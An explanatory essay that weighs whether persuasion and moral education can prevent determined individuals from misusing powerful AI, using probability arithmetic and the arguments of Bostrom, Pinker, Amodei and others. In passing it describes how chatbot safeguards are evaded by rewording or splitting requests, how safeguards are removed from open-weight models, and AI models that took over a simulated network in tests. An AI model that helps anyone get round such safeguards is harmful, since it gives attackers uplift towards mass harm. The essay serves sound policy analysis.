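# Whether persuasion and warnings can prevent misuse of powerful AI by determined individuals

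## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm that its provider and the law forbid. The harm can be small, as when someone has a chatbot write a fraudulent email, or very large, as when someone seeks help with a biological weapon. There are two broad approaches to preventing misuse. One is to change what would-be misusers want, through upbringing, warnings, threats of punishment, or conversations with people who seem dangerous. The other is to make misuse harder, for instance by building AI systems that refuse certain requests or by restricting the sale of materials that an attack needs.

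The question is how effectively persuasion can stop people who intend to do serious harm with powerful AI, and whether some of them will always be impossible to persuade. It is limited to individuals and very small groups. Governments that use AI as a weapon and AI systems that act against their makers' wishes raise separate problems and are outside its scope.

### How an AI model helps its user

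Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes it as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks. The developer runs large amounts of text, images or code through a network of simple connected units, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes, so no programmer writes out the rules for each task. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, and a finished model is more or less a very large file of them.

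The user types a request and the model answers. It can explain a textbook chapter, draft a computer program, or suggest why the program crashed, and the user can keep asking until the program works. An AI agent can work toward a goal with little human involvement, running programs, reading the results and trying again. These tools let people attempt things they lack the skill or time to do themselves.

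The same abilities can be used for good or harm. Systems that write useful code, for example, can also help create malware, meaning software built to do damage (Bengio and colleagues). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an especially clear case from chemistry. In 2022, researchers took an AI system for designing medicines, which penalized toxic molecules, and altered it to reward toxicity instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the known nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make the molecules before they could be used as weapons. But the case shows that the danger of a tool that follows instructions depends on what it is told to do, what it is able to do, and what its user can carry out.

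Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much more a person can do with AI help than with other available sources. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found in a minute gives almost no uplift, however alarming the answer looks. In a February 2026 paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues therefore ask whether novices do better with a language model than with "internet-only resources".

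Uplift also depends on the user's experience. An experienced virologist may gain little from advice that a beginner badly needs, and the beginner may be unable to act on it. In a 2025 laboratory study by Active Site, the language models of the time gave novices little uplift. The obvious explanation was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice. The 2026 models in their comparison advised more accurately, so wrong advice cannot be relied on as a barrier to misuse. The transcripts cannot show whether a beginner using one of those newer models would succeed at the bench.

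*Safeguards* are the measures by which an AI provider makes its system refuse, block or limit harmful help. The provider can train the model to decline certain requests, run filters over what goes in and what comes out, and close the accounts of people who keep asking. Bengio and colleagues judge that such measures are improving, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. (US government investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used chatbots in covert tests in spring 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.)

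Most safeguards also depend on users reaching the model through its provider. Users of an *open-weight model* do not have to, because anyone can download, run and alter its weights. Open release helps research and business, particularly where people have few resources. But the developer cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

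### The careless, the opportunist and the determined

People who might do harm with AI differ in how they respond to an obstacle, and that difference matters more for this question than their ideology or choice of target.

Careless people do not intend harm, so strictly speaking they are not misusing AI, but the damage they cause could be just as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that is excited to publish an AI system with biological skills because it would speed up research and perhaps save lives, but that gives too little thought to what someone else could do with it. Such a team mostly needs information, because it has every reason to stop once it learns of the danger and believes it is real.

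Opportunists intend to do something wrong, but only if it is easy and reasonably safe. They may want money, or revenge on a former partner, and AI happens to be the quickest way to get it. A refusal may be enough to put them off, and so may a notice that the provider keeps records and passes them to the police. That prevents the harm for now but doesn't reform them, and they might well try again next year if a new tool made the act effortless.

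A *determined individual* is a person, or a very small group, who intends serious harm and keeps trying after a first refusal or obstacle. The five men who released poison on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, acted deliberately rather than through carelessness or because an opportunity arose. They belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult far bigger than the groups at issue here. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world.

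The question is hard only when it concerns determined individuals. They already know that the act is dangerous, which is why they chose it. Many will have heard the moral objection and decided that their cause outweighs it, or that their victims deserve no concern. A threat of prison means little to someone who expects to die in the attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for the most extreme members of this group, the people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

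An opportunist with a growing grievance can become determined, and some people who look determined are still undecided. A provider usually can't tell from a first message which sort of person wrote it, because a student, a novelist and a poisoner can all ask the same question about a toxin.

### Four kinds of persuasion

"Persuasion" covers several activities that have little in common except that they try to influence how people think. The most useful way to separate them is by audience.

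| Kind | Audience | What it tries to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral education | Everyone, or everyone in a profession | Change what people value | Ethics teaching for biology students |
| Public warning | The public and its institutions | Make a danger known | A security chief's speech about AI and bioweapons |
| Deterrent message | Likely offenders | Make an act look risky or futile | A notice that a service reports requests for weapons |
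| Direct persuasion | One known person | Change that person's mind | A relative or counsellor talks to someone who has begun to speak of an attack |

The table does not show that a public warning can prevent an attack without persuading the attacker. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in his annual speech that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons, as CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports. Presumably very few of the people who heard him were planning to build a bioweapon. If the speech prevents an attack, it will most likely be because a minister funds defences or a company tightens its safeguards, without any change in the attacker's intentions. The warning would then have succeeded, but this would not be evidence that warnings can dissuade attackers.

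Direct persuasion is the only one of the four that can answer a particular person's reasons, but it requires somebody to know who that person is. A man's sister can argue with him if he tells her what he is planning, but if he tells nobody, only messages for a wide audience can reach him. The exception is when someone is watching closely enough to notice him, and watching people is itself a form of control.

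The most demanding standard for any of these methods is *universal reach*, which means success with every person who could cause the harm. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is the right standard.

### The two positions

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when many people have access to a powerful technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation". They cite an estimate that some 30,000 people already had the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They take the chance of an engineered pandemic to be proportional to the number of such people, which they think AI assistants could multiply many times. The case against relying on persuasion is that even if it worked on nearly all of these people, one of the rest could still start a pandemic. On this view, moral education and warnings are worth having because they reduce the number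 of possible attackers, but the main defence must also work on people who have heard the arguments against misuse and rejected them.

The opposing position holds that very few people want mass harm to begin with, and that norms explain much of this. The estimate of 30,000 also supports this position, because it suggests that a great many people have had the means to make a dangerous pathogen, yet hardly any seem to have wanted to use one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe biological weapons as a taboo among the international community. Such a taboo takes little effort to maintain and works where no filter or inspector is present. Controls also sometimes fail, as the record of safeguards shows, and they mostly burden innocent people: the researcher whose legitimate question is refused, the small company that loses a free model, and the millions of users whose conversations someone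 now reads. Defenders of this position need not claim that persuasion reaches everybody. They can argue that controls don't either, so it is unfair to require this of persuasion alone.

The answer depends heavily on why mass attacks have been rare. Perhaps few people wanted to carry one out, or perhaps enough people did but could not manage it. McCallum gave some support to the second explanation when he took questions after his speech. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying that "many terrorists would dearly love" to have chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but that this has not been easy for them to achieve. Both explanations could be right, with norms restraining most biologists and difficulty restraining most terrorists. In that case AI would leave biologists roughly as restrained as before but reduce the difficulty that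 restrains terrorists.

The latest official assessments, up to the start of December 2026, suggest that this erosion is well under way in cyberattacks and possible in biology. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, reports on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took control of it without human help in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The newer of the two needed a median of $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test favoured the models in some respects, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than intended. The result shows what the models can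 do on their own, but AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much they would help a human attacker. The official evidence on biology is thinner and is mostly judgement. McCallum said on 13 October that AI-enabled bioweapons were "not yet realised", but that he gave this misuse the most weight, and he worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could gain capability if safeguards failed. Eleven days later, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in public money and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats.

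## Why persuading almost everyone may not be enough

Even if each person is very unlikely to attempt a mass attack, it can be almost certain that somebody will if enough people have the means. Most of the case against relying on persuasion rests on this point. Simple arithmetic shows that the point is strong, but also that it depends heavily on numbers nobody knows.

### From one person to a billion users

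Suppose that N people can use a powerful AI system, and that over the next ten years each of them has the same small probability p of trying to commit mass murder with it. One person refrains with probability 1 − p. If people decide independently of each other, the probability that all N refrain is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one attempt is the remainder:

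1 − (1 − p)^N

A simpler version is accurate enough when p is tiny. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is then almost exactly −p, so (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−Np), where e is the constant 2.718. The chance of at least one attempt becomes:

1 − e^(−Np)

If N people could misuse a powerful AI and each has a probability p of trying, the expected number of attempts is Np. In this model, the danger depends only on that product. A million people who each have a one-in-100,000 chance of trying are as dangerous as a billion who each have a one-in-100-million chance, because the expected number of attempts is 10 in both cases.

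Suppose a billion people have access to a powerful AI, and each has a one in 100 million chance of attempting to misuse it over a decade. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, since nobody has measured the real rate. Ten attempts are then expected over the decade, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 per cent. If schools, warnings and counsellors together stopped 90 per cent of attempts, that would be an astonishing success for any social programme, but one attempt would still be expected and the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. Stopping 99 per cent of attempts would lower that chance to about 10 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent would require stopping 99.9 per cent of them.

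This calculation still overstates what persuasion can do, because it treats all ten would-be attackers as equally open to it. Suppose instead that persuasion stops nine of them 95 per cent of the time and never stops the tenth. The nine would then account for 0.45 expected attempts and the tenth for 1, making 1.45 in total and the chance of at least one attempt about 77 per cent. Perfect success with the nine would only lower that chance to 63 per cent. It would fall that far only because the "one" is an average, so some decades would have two such people and more than a third would have none. Overall, this programme stops 85.5 per cent of attempts, which is close to its limit of 90 per cent, but someone who saw only the average success rate could wrongly expect more effort to improve it much further.

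Many attempts also fail. If each one succeeds with probability s, the expected number of successes is Nps, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−Nps). The last column of the table uses a success rate of one in ten, again only for illustration.

| Effect of persuasion | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | over 99.99% | 63% |
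| Stops 90% | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| Stops 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| Stops 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Stops 95% of nine, never the tenth | 1.45 | 77% | 13% |

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of people who try multiplied by their average chance of success. Cutting that chance to a tenth therefore prevents as many successful attacks as persuading nine in ten would-be attackers not to try, and it also hinders the one who isn't persuaded. But an AI model that raised the chance of success from one in 100 to one in ten would cancel the benefit of persuading 90 per cent of would-be attackers.

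The assumption of independence is not quite right either, because attackers copy one another. For a given expected number of attempts, copying makes a decade with no attacks more likely, but it also makes a decade with at least one attack more likely to have several.

### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

The best-known version of the argument is a thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb that used one turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

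In this imaginary history, Szilard first tries persuasion. Few physicists will stop publishing if he doesn't tell them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Even if he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics, the expelled students and professors will wonder what the danger is, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will discover it independently. The authorities could try to confiscate glass, metal and batteries, but these are everywhere. Many cities are eventually destroyed, some by nihilists or extortionists and others by people who just want to see what would happen.

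Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act. States also have no reliable mechanism for cooperating on the gravest global problems. People have a wide range of motives, and some, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, are willing to destroy civilization.

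The danger depends on how easy a weapon is to make and how much damage each one does. If five semi-skilled people could build a nuclear device in a year, most cities might survive. But if the same five people could instead make a disease in that time that killed billions from a single release, one group would be enough to destroy civilization, and Bostrom thinks this would probably happen within a few years.

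Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred. Among a billion users, that would mean more than 1,000 people, a hundred times the number in the illustration above. Bringing the chance of any attempt down to 1 per cent would require persuading about 99.999 per cent of those people. Bostrom gives no data for the one-in-a-million figure. He argues that human character varies so much that, for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, someone in a large enough population will choose it. He writes that this "almost follows" from the law of large numbers.

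A large population makes an attempt likely only if the fraction of people who would try is not too small. The law of large numbers describes averages in a large population and sets no minimum for that fraction. If one person in a trillion would try in a given decade, a billion users would yield, on average, one attempt every thousand decades. So the argument needs an empirical claim about how common the motive is. The best support Bostrom offers is an analogy, in a note, with hackers who already shut down city services for money, politics or curiosity. He grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a city, but thinks the psychology may be similar.

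### What changing motives could achieve

Bostrom treats persuasion as a form of "preference modification", which covers any way of changing what people want. He doubts that it would be much of a defence against weapons that individuals can use. If one person could cause the disaster, reducing the number of people willing to do so achieves nothing unless that number reaches zero, which may be impossible. Even if the disaster required several hundred people to act, one in each of several hundred cities, he considers that a very low bar for it to happen.

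Bostrom's most specific claim is that halving the residual of would-be attackers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, so nobody knows whether devastating civilization would take one attacker, ten, or several thousand. Bostrom proposes treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents disaster only if the number required lies between half the original total and the full total. That range covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so halving the attackers removes about a tenth of the risk if the possibilities span three orders of magnitude, and a twentieth if they span six.

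By the same estimate, persuading 90 per cent of the residual would remove one order of magnitude, or between a sixth and a third of the risk, which is far less than 90 per cent but still meaningful. The estimate also counts only the collapse of civilization. In the world of easy nukes, halving the number of attackers would save about half the cities they would otherwise have destroyed, and the people living there would presumably consider that worthwhile even if civilization still collapsed.

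Bostrom expects more from attention to motives in one situation, when only specialists can use a dangerous technology at first, such as biologists in one type of laboratory. Screening applicants for those jobs could noticeably reduce the danger for a few years, and that time could be used to build lasting defences. Screening selects people with safer motives rather than changing anyone's mind. It works because the group is small and somebody already knows who its members are.

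He adds in a note that a kinder population could help indirectly. Even if no attackers changed their minds, slightly more benevolent people might cooperate better and accept stronger institutions (he mentions proposals for moral enhancement). He concludes that changing preferences could be "a useful adjunct to other means" but would offer only very partial protection on its own. He thinks extremely effective policing based on surveillance is the measure that could cover most cases.

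### Why would anyone ask a computer to destroy humanity?

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, responds to the objection that nobody in their right mind would instruct an AI to cause a catastrophe. He points to history, which has plenty of genocides and of wars that killed much of the population on the side that started them. Most people may be compassionate, he says, but a few with violent or misguided intentions are enough to cause a catastrophe if they get hold of very dangerous technology. He also cites Chaos-GPT, a program that somebody set up, as a joke, with the goal of destroying humanity. The program was far too weak to do any harm, but its creator needed no strong motive to give it that goal.

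*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a companion essay by Bengio, lists states of mind that might lead someone to misuse AI: anger over injustice, hatred fed by racism, conspiracy theories or cults, sociopathy, and psychotic episodes. Bengio thinks the damage has been limited so far because these states are somewhat rare and people in them have lacked the means to cause a catastrophe. Accessible AI would give them those means. Some of these states seem more open to persuasion than others. Someone furious about a real injustice might respond to an apology or a remedy, but it is hard to see what argument would reach someone in a psychotic episode.

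Bengio also proposes a formula for the overall risk, meant for experts to fill in with their own estimates:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

PA is the probability that within ten years a midsize company will be able to afford an AI system that outperforms people at a vast range of tasks. Given such a system, PB is the probability that someone will deliberately instruct it to do something catastrophic, and PC is the probability that someone's instructions will accidentally make it dangerous. PD is the probability that existing defences will then prevent the catastrophe. The middle part repeats the "at least one" calculation, with two routes to disaster instead of N people.

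Bengio leaves the values open, but if, for example, PA is 0.5, PB 0.9, PC 0.5 and PD 0.8, the risk is 9.5 per cent. Even if persuasion reached every malicious person and reduced PB to zero, the risk would still be 5 per cent, because careless people would remain. Warnings have the best chance of reaching the careless, so informing them could do about as much good as persuading all the malicious. It would do less in this example because PB is so high, but more if the values of PB and PC were swapped.

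Bengio adds that restricting access "by a factor 1000" would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This divides N by 1,000, which has the same effect as persuading 99.9 per cent of would-be attackers and needs nobody's agreement. The size of the reduction depends on how many attempts were expected to begin with. If only 0.1 were expected, the chance of at least one falls from about 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent, very nearly a thousandfold. If ten were expected, it falls from near certainty to 1 per cent, a hundredfold. With the 1,000 attackers that Bostrom's figure would imply, one attempt would still be expected and the chance of at least one would still be 63 per cent. Bengio's remark therefore holds if attempts were already rare. It also assumes that the people who keep their access are no more dangerous than the ones who lose it, but a determined individual will work hard to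 keep it.

### Many small harms or one great one

How important it is to persuade everyone depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 people plan to use AI to defraud an average of ten victims each, and a campaign talks half of them out of it. About 5,000 people keep their money, or fewer if the swindlers who ignored the campaign are the busiest ones. The campaign has still done good, even though 500 swindlers remain. When harms are limited and repeated, persuasion is worth roughly the share of the harm it prevents, so it shouldn't be judged by whether it reaches everyone.

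Persuading almost everyone may not be enough when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose there are ten attempts a decade and one in ten succeeds, so the average wait for the first disaster is ten years. Persuading half of the would-be attackers not to try doubles the wait to twenty years. The chance of a disaster within ten years falls from 63 per cent to 39 per cent, which is a real gain. Over fifty years, however, it falls only from 99 per cent to 92 per cent, so persuasion mostly postpones the disaster if nothing else changes.

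But other things may well change while a disaster is delayed. Suppose a good defence, such as much faster vaccines, is five years away. Halving the rate of attack then lowers the chance of disaster before the defence arrives from 39 per cent to 22 per cent, and the danger is much smaller once it arrives. Bostrom similarly describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and notes that even one month's delay in a dangerous invention could matter if every month without a defence carries a significant risk. The value of imperfect persuasion therefore depends a lot on whether anyone is using the time to build a defence. If no defence will ever work, delay only adds years before a disaster, though those years would still matter to the people who live through them.

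### Motive and skill have rarely met

The strongest reply to the argument from numbers is that people who want to kill millions can't do so without the ability, and people with the ability hardly ever seem to want to. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made this point in *Enlightenment now* (2018), a year before Bostrom's paper appeared. He starts with the proportion of people who want to commit mass murder, narrows it to those who could make an effective biological or cyber weapon, and then to "the sliver of that sliver whose schemes will actually succeed". Only a small fraction of those successful schemes would end civilization, and life would go on after the other disasters.

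In a world of eight billion, Bostrom's one person in a million comes to 8,000 people. If one in 1,000 of them has the skill, eight are left. If each of those eight makes one attempt, with a one in 100 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8 per cent. These fractions are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that someone can take a fairly gloomy view of human nature and still expect things to go well, as long as skill stays scarce and attempts keep failing.

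In 2017, Steven Pinker accepted a $400 bet with the astronomer Martin Rees, who had wagered that an act of bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together, presents both sides. Pinker argues that lone evil geniuses rarely pull off technological feats, and that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance. Rees replies that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world. He fears a deranged loner with biological expertise who thinks there are too many people and doesn't care which of them die.

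The two agreed to defer settling the bet because they could not rule out that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. In December 2024, Ridley (2024) expected that Rees would have to pay at the end of the month, and thought this was the wrong result. Whoever pays, the bet is a poor test of how many people want to commit mass murder, because it covers accidents as well as attacks. A laboratory leak would have won it for Rees even if nobody meant any harm.

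Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of Pinker's argument about the past. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, discipline and a lot to lose, whereas a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the discipline to learn how. If so, multiplying the share of people with the motive by the share with the skill overstates the danger, because people with one are less likely to have the other.

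Amodei worries that AI could break this link by giving a loner an expert's ability. In the billion-user example, suppose one person in 1,000 has the necessary skill. If skill and motive were unrelated, the ten would-be attackers would include 0.01 skilled ones on average. If skilled people were ten times less likely to want an attack, the average would be about 0.001. If an AI model made everyone skilled enough, it would be 10. The number of would-be attackers is the same in all three cases, and moral education would have to reduce it ten-thousandfold to offset the rise from 0.001 to 10. This is an extreme case, but it shows why the rarity of past attacks is less reassuring than it seems.

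Amodei names two exceptions to this link. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks. In another passage, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Amodei concedes that many terrorists are relatively well educated. This weakens his premise somewhat. If educated people turn to terrorism fairly often, lack of education cannot be what has prevented mass attacks, and educated terrorists must have lacked either the specific skill or the wish to kill indiscriminately.

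Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection to his own fears, which is that a violent person who could carry out a biological attack may not want to. The attack may well infect him, it is hard to aim at particular enemies, and it lacks the military glamour that many violent people fantasize about. It may also take months of patient work, which most disturbed people could not sustain even with an AI model guiding them. Amodei thinks this objection is too weak to rely on, because ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were, and because a rare motive needs to arise only once. The second reason is the argument from numbers again, and its strength depends on how rare the motive is. He does say he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He is not a neutral judge, since he heads a company that sells the models and lobbies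 for rules about them.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the skill that AI might supply

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the clearest case of motive without enough skill. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money. It sought both nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of their buildings in Tokyo, but they used a harmless strain from animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin, but the batch used on the subway was impure, and the attackers released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. The attack killed 13 people (14 by Amodei's count) and could have killed far more with better technique.

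The Aum Shinrikyo case supports both sides. It shows that a well-funded group can want mass death, so the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause a catastrophe whatever the incentives, does exist. It also supports Pinker's argument that very few people have both the will and the ability to cause such destruction, because the cult's money and commitment produced a much smaller disaster than it had hoped for. Its members had grown up in a peaceful society with strong norms against killing, and some had been to good universities, but their leader persuaded them more strongly than that upbringing had.

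AI might have supplied some of the skill the cult lacked. Some of its failures look like mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser would have caught. Others were practical, and advice is less able to make up for a lack of practice. Amodei worries about help that resembles technical support, in which a model guides an ordinary person through a long process and corrects what goes wrong over weeks or months. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements suggested its models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. If a model triples s, persuasion has to stop two thirds of all attackers just to keep the risk where it was. But the figure is a company's estimate about parts of the process, and the laboratory study of novices, done in the same year, found little uplift. For biology, the evidence does not support assuming that AI raises everybody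 to an expert's level, as the extreme case above did.

AI could also help a plot by making it smaller. Aum needed many people because no single member knew everything, and each extra member might make a mistake, lose heart or talk to the police. If a model replaces most of the specialists, fewer people could defect or talk the others out of it. But surveillance might become easier, because a plotter who relies on a commercial AI service is describing his plans to a company. Of the four things that Pinker expects to ruin a plot, AI therefore makes incompetence and defection less of an obstacle, perhaps leaves mishaps about as likely as before, and could make discovery more likely, at least until the plotter switches to a model on his own computer.

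### Objections to Bostrom's hypothesis

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Michael Nielsen, a researcher who takes the idea seriously, describes a rival view in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). His Friendly World Hypothesis holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He regards the two hypotheses as opposite ends of a range of positions. In a friendly world, persuading most people would be enough, since those who remained unpersuaded could do only limited damage.

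Nielsen also observes that whether a simple recipe for disaster exists depends on more than physics. For instance, a virus causes a pandemic only if people's immune systems cannot cope with it. This helps Bostrom's critics, because it means that people can make a vulnerable world safer by changing the conditions an attack depends on. Bostrom's hypothesis has another weakness, which neither man dwells on. It predicts trouble "at some point" if technology continues to develop but sets no date, so no number of peaceful years could refute it. That makes it an awkward basis for deciding how much liberty to give up now.

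Pinker objects to this style of reasoning because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the catastrophes, so a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 mostly expresses how confident the person stating it feels. That applies to every value of p in this section. He adds that false alarms can be catastrophic too, as with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. If even one successful misuse is always unacceptable, there is no obvious limit to what a government may do to prevent it. This is a strong objection to drastic remedies but a weaker reason to expect safety, because we can't assume that an unknown p is small.

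In the article with Rees, Pinker also argues that the odds are against any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before. Nielsen argues that people seldom find new weapons by chance, but by searching with a better understanding of how nature works. This counts against Pinker's argument, because a long period without such an event before anyone had that understanding is weak evidence about what will happen afterward.

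The absence of known attempts to start a pandemic puts a rough upper limit on p, the chance that someone able to start one would try. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people could already create new pathogens. If each of them had a one-in-10,000 chance of trying to start a pandemic, we would expect three attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5 per cent. No attempts are known, so the true figure for these people is probably lower. But the chance of seeing none would be 97 per cent if the figure were one in a million and nearly 100 per cent if it were one in 100 million, so the record fits both almost equally well. Among a billion people with the same ability, one in a million would mean 1,000 attempts, and one in 100 million would mean ten.

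## What moral education can and cannot change

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that moral education is probably too weak for a world in which small groups can kill millions. They want researchers to also look for drugs, genetic treatments or other biomedical ways to make people morally better, which they call moral bioenhancement. Their proposal started a long dispute among philosophers, and many of the objections also apply to ordinary moral education.

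### The argument that teaching is too weak

The first version of the argument dates from 2008. John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, a critical reply, quotes its five claims. In simpler words they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups, and even single people, harm millions.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of humanity wants to do this, a huge population is bound to include some such people, unless humanity becomes far more moral.
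4. Moral improvement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Until it is, scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse, and drugs or implants that made people cleverer would add to the danger by speeding science up.

The third claim repeats the argument from numbers. The first is less obvious. In its defense, Persson and Savulescu argue that most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu accept the example but reply that a rescuer has to be present when a threat arises, which is rare, whereas a killer needs only victims. On the second claim, they expect perhaps millions of people to gain the power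 to destroy life on Earth this century, and they list artificial intelligence among the possible means.

Persson and Savulescu doubt education because they think being good takes motivation as well as knowledge. People can know what is right and still give in to selfishness or to hostility toward outsiders, which philosophers call weakness of will. Persson and Savulescu suggest that this is why people have improved so little morally since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, while technology has advanced enormously. Some of the history counts against this hypothesis. They themselves cite Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. They respond that a single outbreak of violence could now end all life.

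Weakness of will also doesn't explain the actions of many determined individuals. Someone who has planned for a year to release a pathogen, and who thinks his cause justifies it, is acting on his values. In a discussion with his readers in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, Alexander Andersson points out that more willpower could make such a person worse. Persson and Savulescu would answer that they want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, not motivation in general. More altruism would presumably make it harder for someone to kill strangers, but a stronger sense of justice might not, because some attackers believe they are avenging an injustice.

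In any case, no such treatment exists. In *Unfit for the Future*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) argue that the future of the species depends on finding one, but they concede, in a passage Andersson quotes, that no biomedical means with sufficiently precise effects have been discovered and "perhaps they never will be". Moral bioenhancement therefore won't stop anybody from misusing AI in the next few years.

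### Compulsion and privacy

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, because "those who should take them are least likely to be inclined to use them" (quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate). They have since added that some treatments could be voluntary, and in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement* they agree with a critic that one use might be to help people keep resolutions they have already made. That could help someone who is afraid of his own temper, but it would not stop someone who has resolved to kill.

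As long as no treatment exists, governments can restrict liberty instead. Kaj Sotala's *Book review* (2012) says that *Unfit for the Future* argues people should be ready to give up their privacy so that the authorities can stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and that it dismisses a moral right to privacy in only four pages. Sotala objects that privacy protects people with strange but harmless inclinations, whom a frightened public would treat as dangerous. He adds that if everyone could watch everyone else, people would censor themselves and ordinary behaviour would begin to look suspicious. He thinks the resulting misery might outweigh the harm from even several nuclear terrorist attacks.

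Persson and Savulescu later explained that they deny only a *moral* right to stop others from learning true things about oneself. A state may still have good reason to create legal privacy rights for the common good. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because the harms Sotala lists are the kind that could justify such rights.

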